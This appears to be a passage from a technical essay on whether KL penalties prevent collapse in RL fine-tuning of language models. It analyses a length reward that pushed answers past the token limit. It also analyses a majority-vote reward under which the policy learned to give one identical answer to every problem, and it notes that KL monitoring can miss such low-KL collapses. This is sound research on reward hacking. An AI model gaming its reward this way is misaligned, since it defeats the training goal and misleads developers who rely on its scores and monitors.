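Accuracy fell by 17 points while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. A budget of 5 or 10 nats therefore appears far too loose to prevent such a drop.

But the logged KL is probably an average per token, as in GRPO's loss, rather than the KL of whole responses. The paper doesn't specify which. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy at a KL of K can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(K/2). If the logged values were for whole responses, the policy could have moved at most 2 percentage points from the initial policy at step 15 and 6 at step 45. The two checkpoints could then differ by at most about 8 points, and half of the drop would have to be noise. Responses averaged 136 tokens early in training, so 0.00725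 per token would be about 1 nat per response, roughly the KL of best-of-six.

Noise could well explain part of the drop. It comes from a single training run with randomly sampled answers, and its size, 14 questions out of 84, is a little over two standard errors if we treat the two tests as independent.

Even if the whole drop is real, it is compatible with the proxy-reliability rationale. In this experiment, a score that mostly measured length was already slightly negatively related to correctness before training. If the proxy itself had no positive correlation with correctness at that point, the best KL budget was zero. The drop would instead contradict the idea that a small KL is safe whatever the proxy.

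The much larger collapse later in training came mostly from responses that lacked an answer in the required format. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy ended at 7%, but only about 35 responses (11%) still contained a properly formatted answer, and 66% of those were correct. The reward for length had pushed responses up to the 256-token limit, and the answer was supposed to come last, so Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the limit may have cut it off.

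### Majority votes and the answer token

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner case in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. One reward compared each answer with the known one. The other, designed for problems without known answers, gave a point to every response that agreed with the most common answer among eight samples. Training used GRPO with λ = 0.005 for both rewards.

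Training was stable when rewards came from known answers, but with majority votes, accuracy first improved and then collapsed. In longer runs it fell to nearly zero while the KL term stayed low. The policy ended up giving the same final answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches. All eight answers to each problem then match, so each gets the full reward. This makes every advantage zero, so the reward provides no gradient to change the policy.

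This needs very little KL because the final answer is a small part of the response. Suppose the answer is one token of a 1,000-token response and the initial policy would give the favored answer 1% of the time. Always giving that answer adds 4.6 nats of KL to the response, or 0.0046 nats per token. At λ = 0.005, the penalty is 0.023, while the reward can be as high as 1. Ye and colleagues measured KL separately on the answer and the reasoning, and found that it rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning.

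A larger λ might have prevented the collapse, but it would have discouraged the model from learning correct answers too. If the model gets a problem right 1% of the time, learning to answer it correctly also takes at least 4.6 nats of KL. The KL is the same whether the policy learns the right answer or learns to repeat a wrong one, so the penalty can't target only the wrong answer.

KL can also rise sharply during a collapse, as it did when Ye and colleagues rewarded the model's confidence in its own responses. A developer monitoring KL would have noticed this collapse but missed the low-KL one.

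Their solution does not change λ. It scores each response by how common its answer is in the group and stops the training signal from acting directly on the answer tokens, so the policy can increase agreement only by changing its reasoning. The models then trained stably, and the 7B model averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers and 41.4% for the best checkpoint with ordinary majority votes. Letting a quarter of the signal reach the answer tokens was still safe, but accuracy slowly declined with half, and training collapsed quickly with three quarters.
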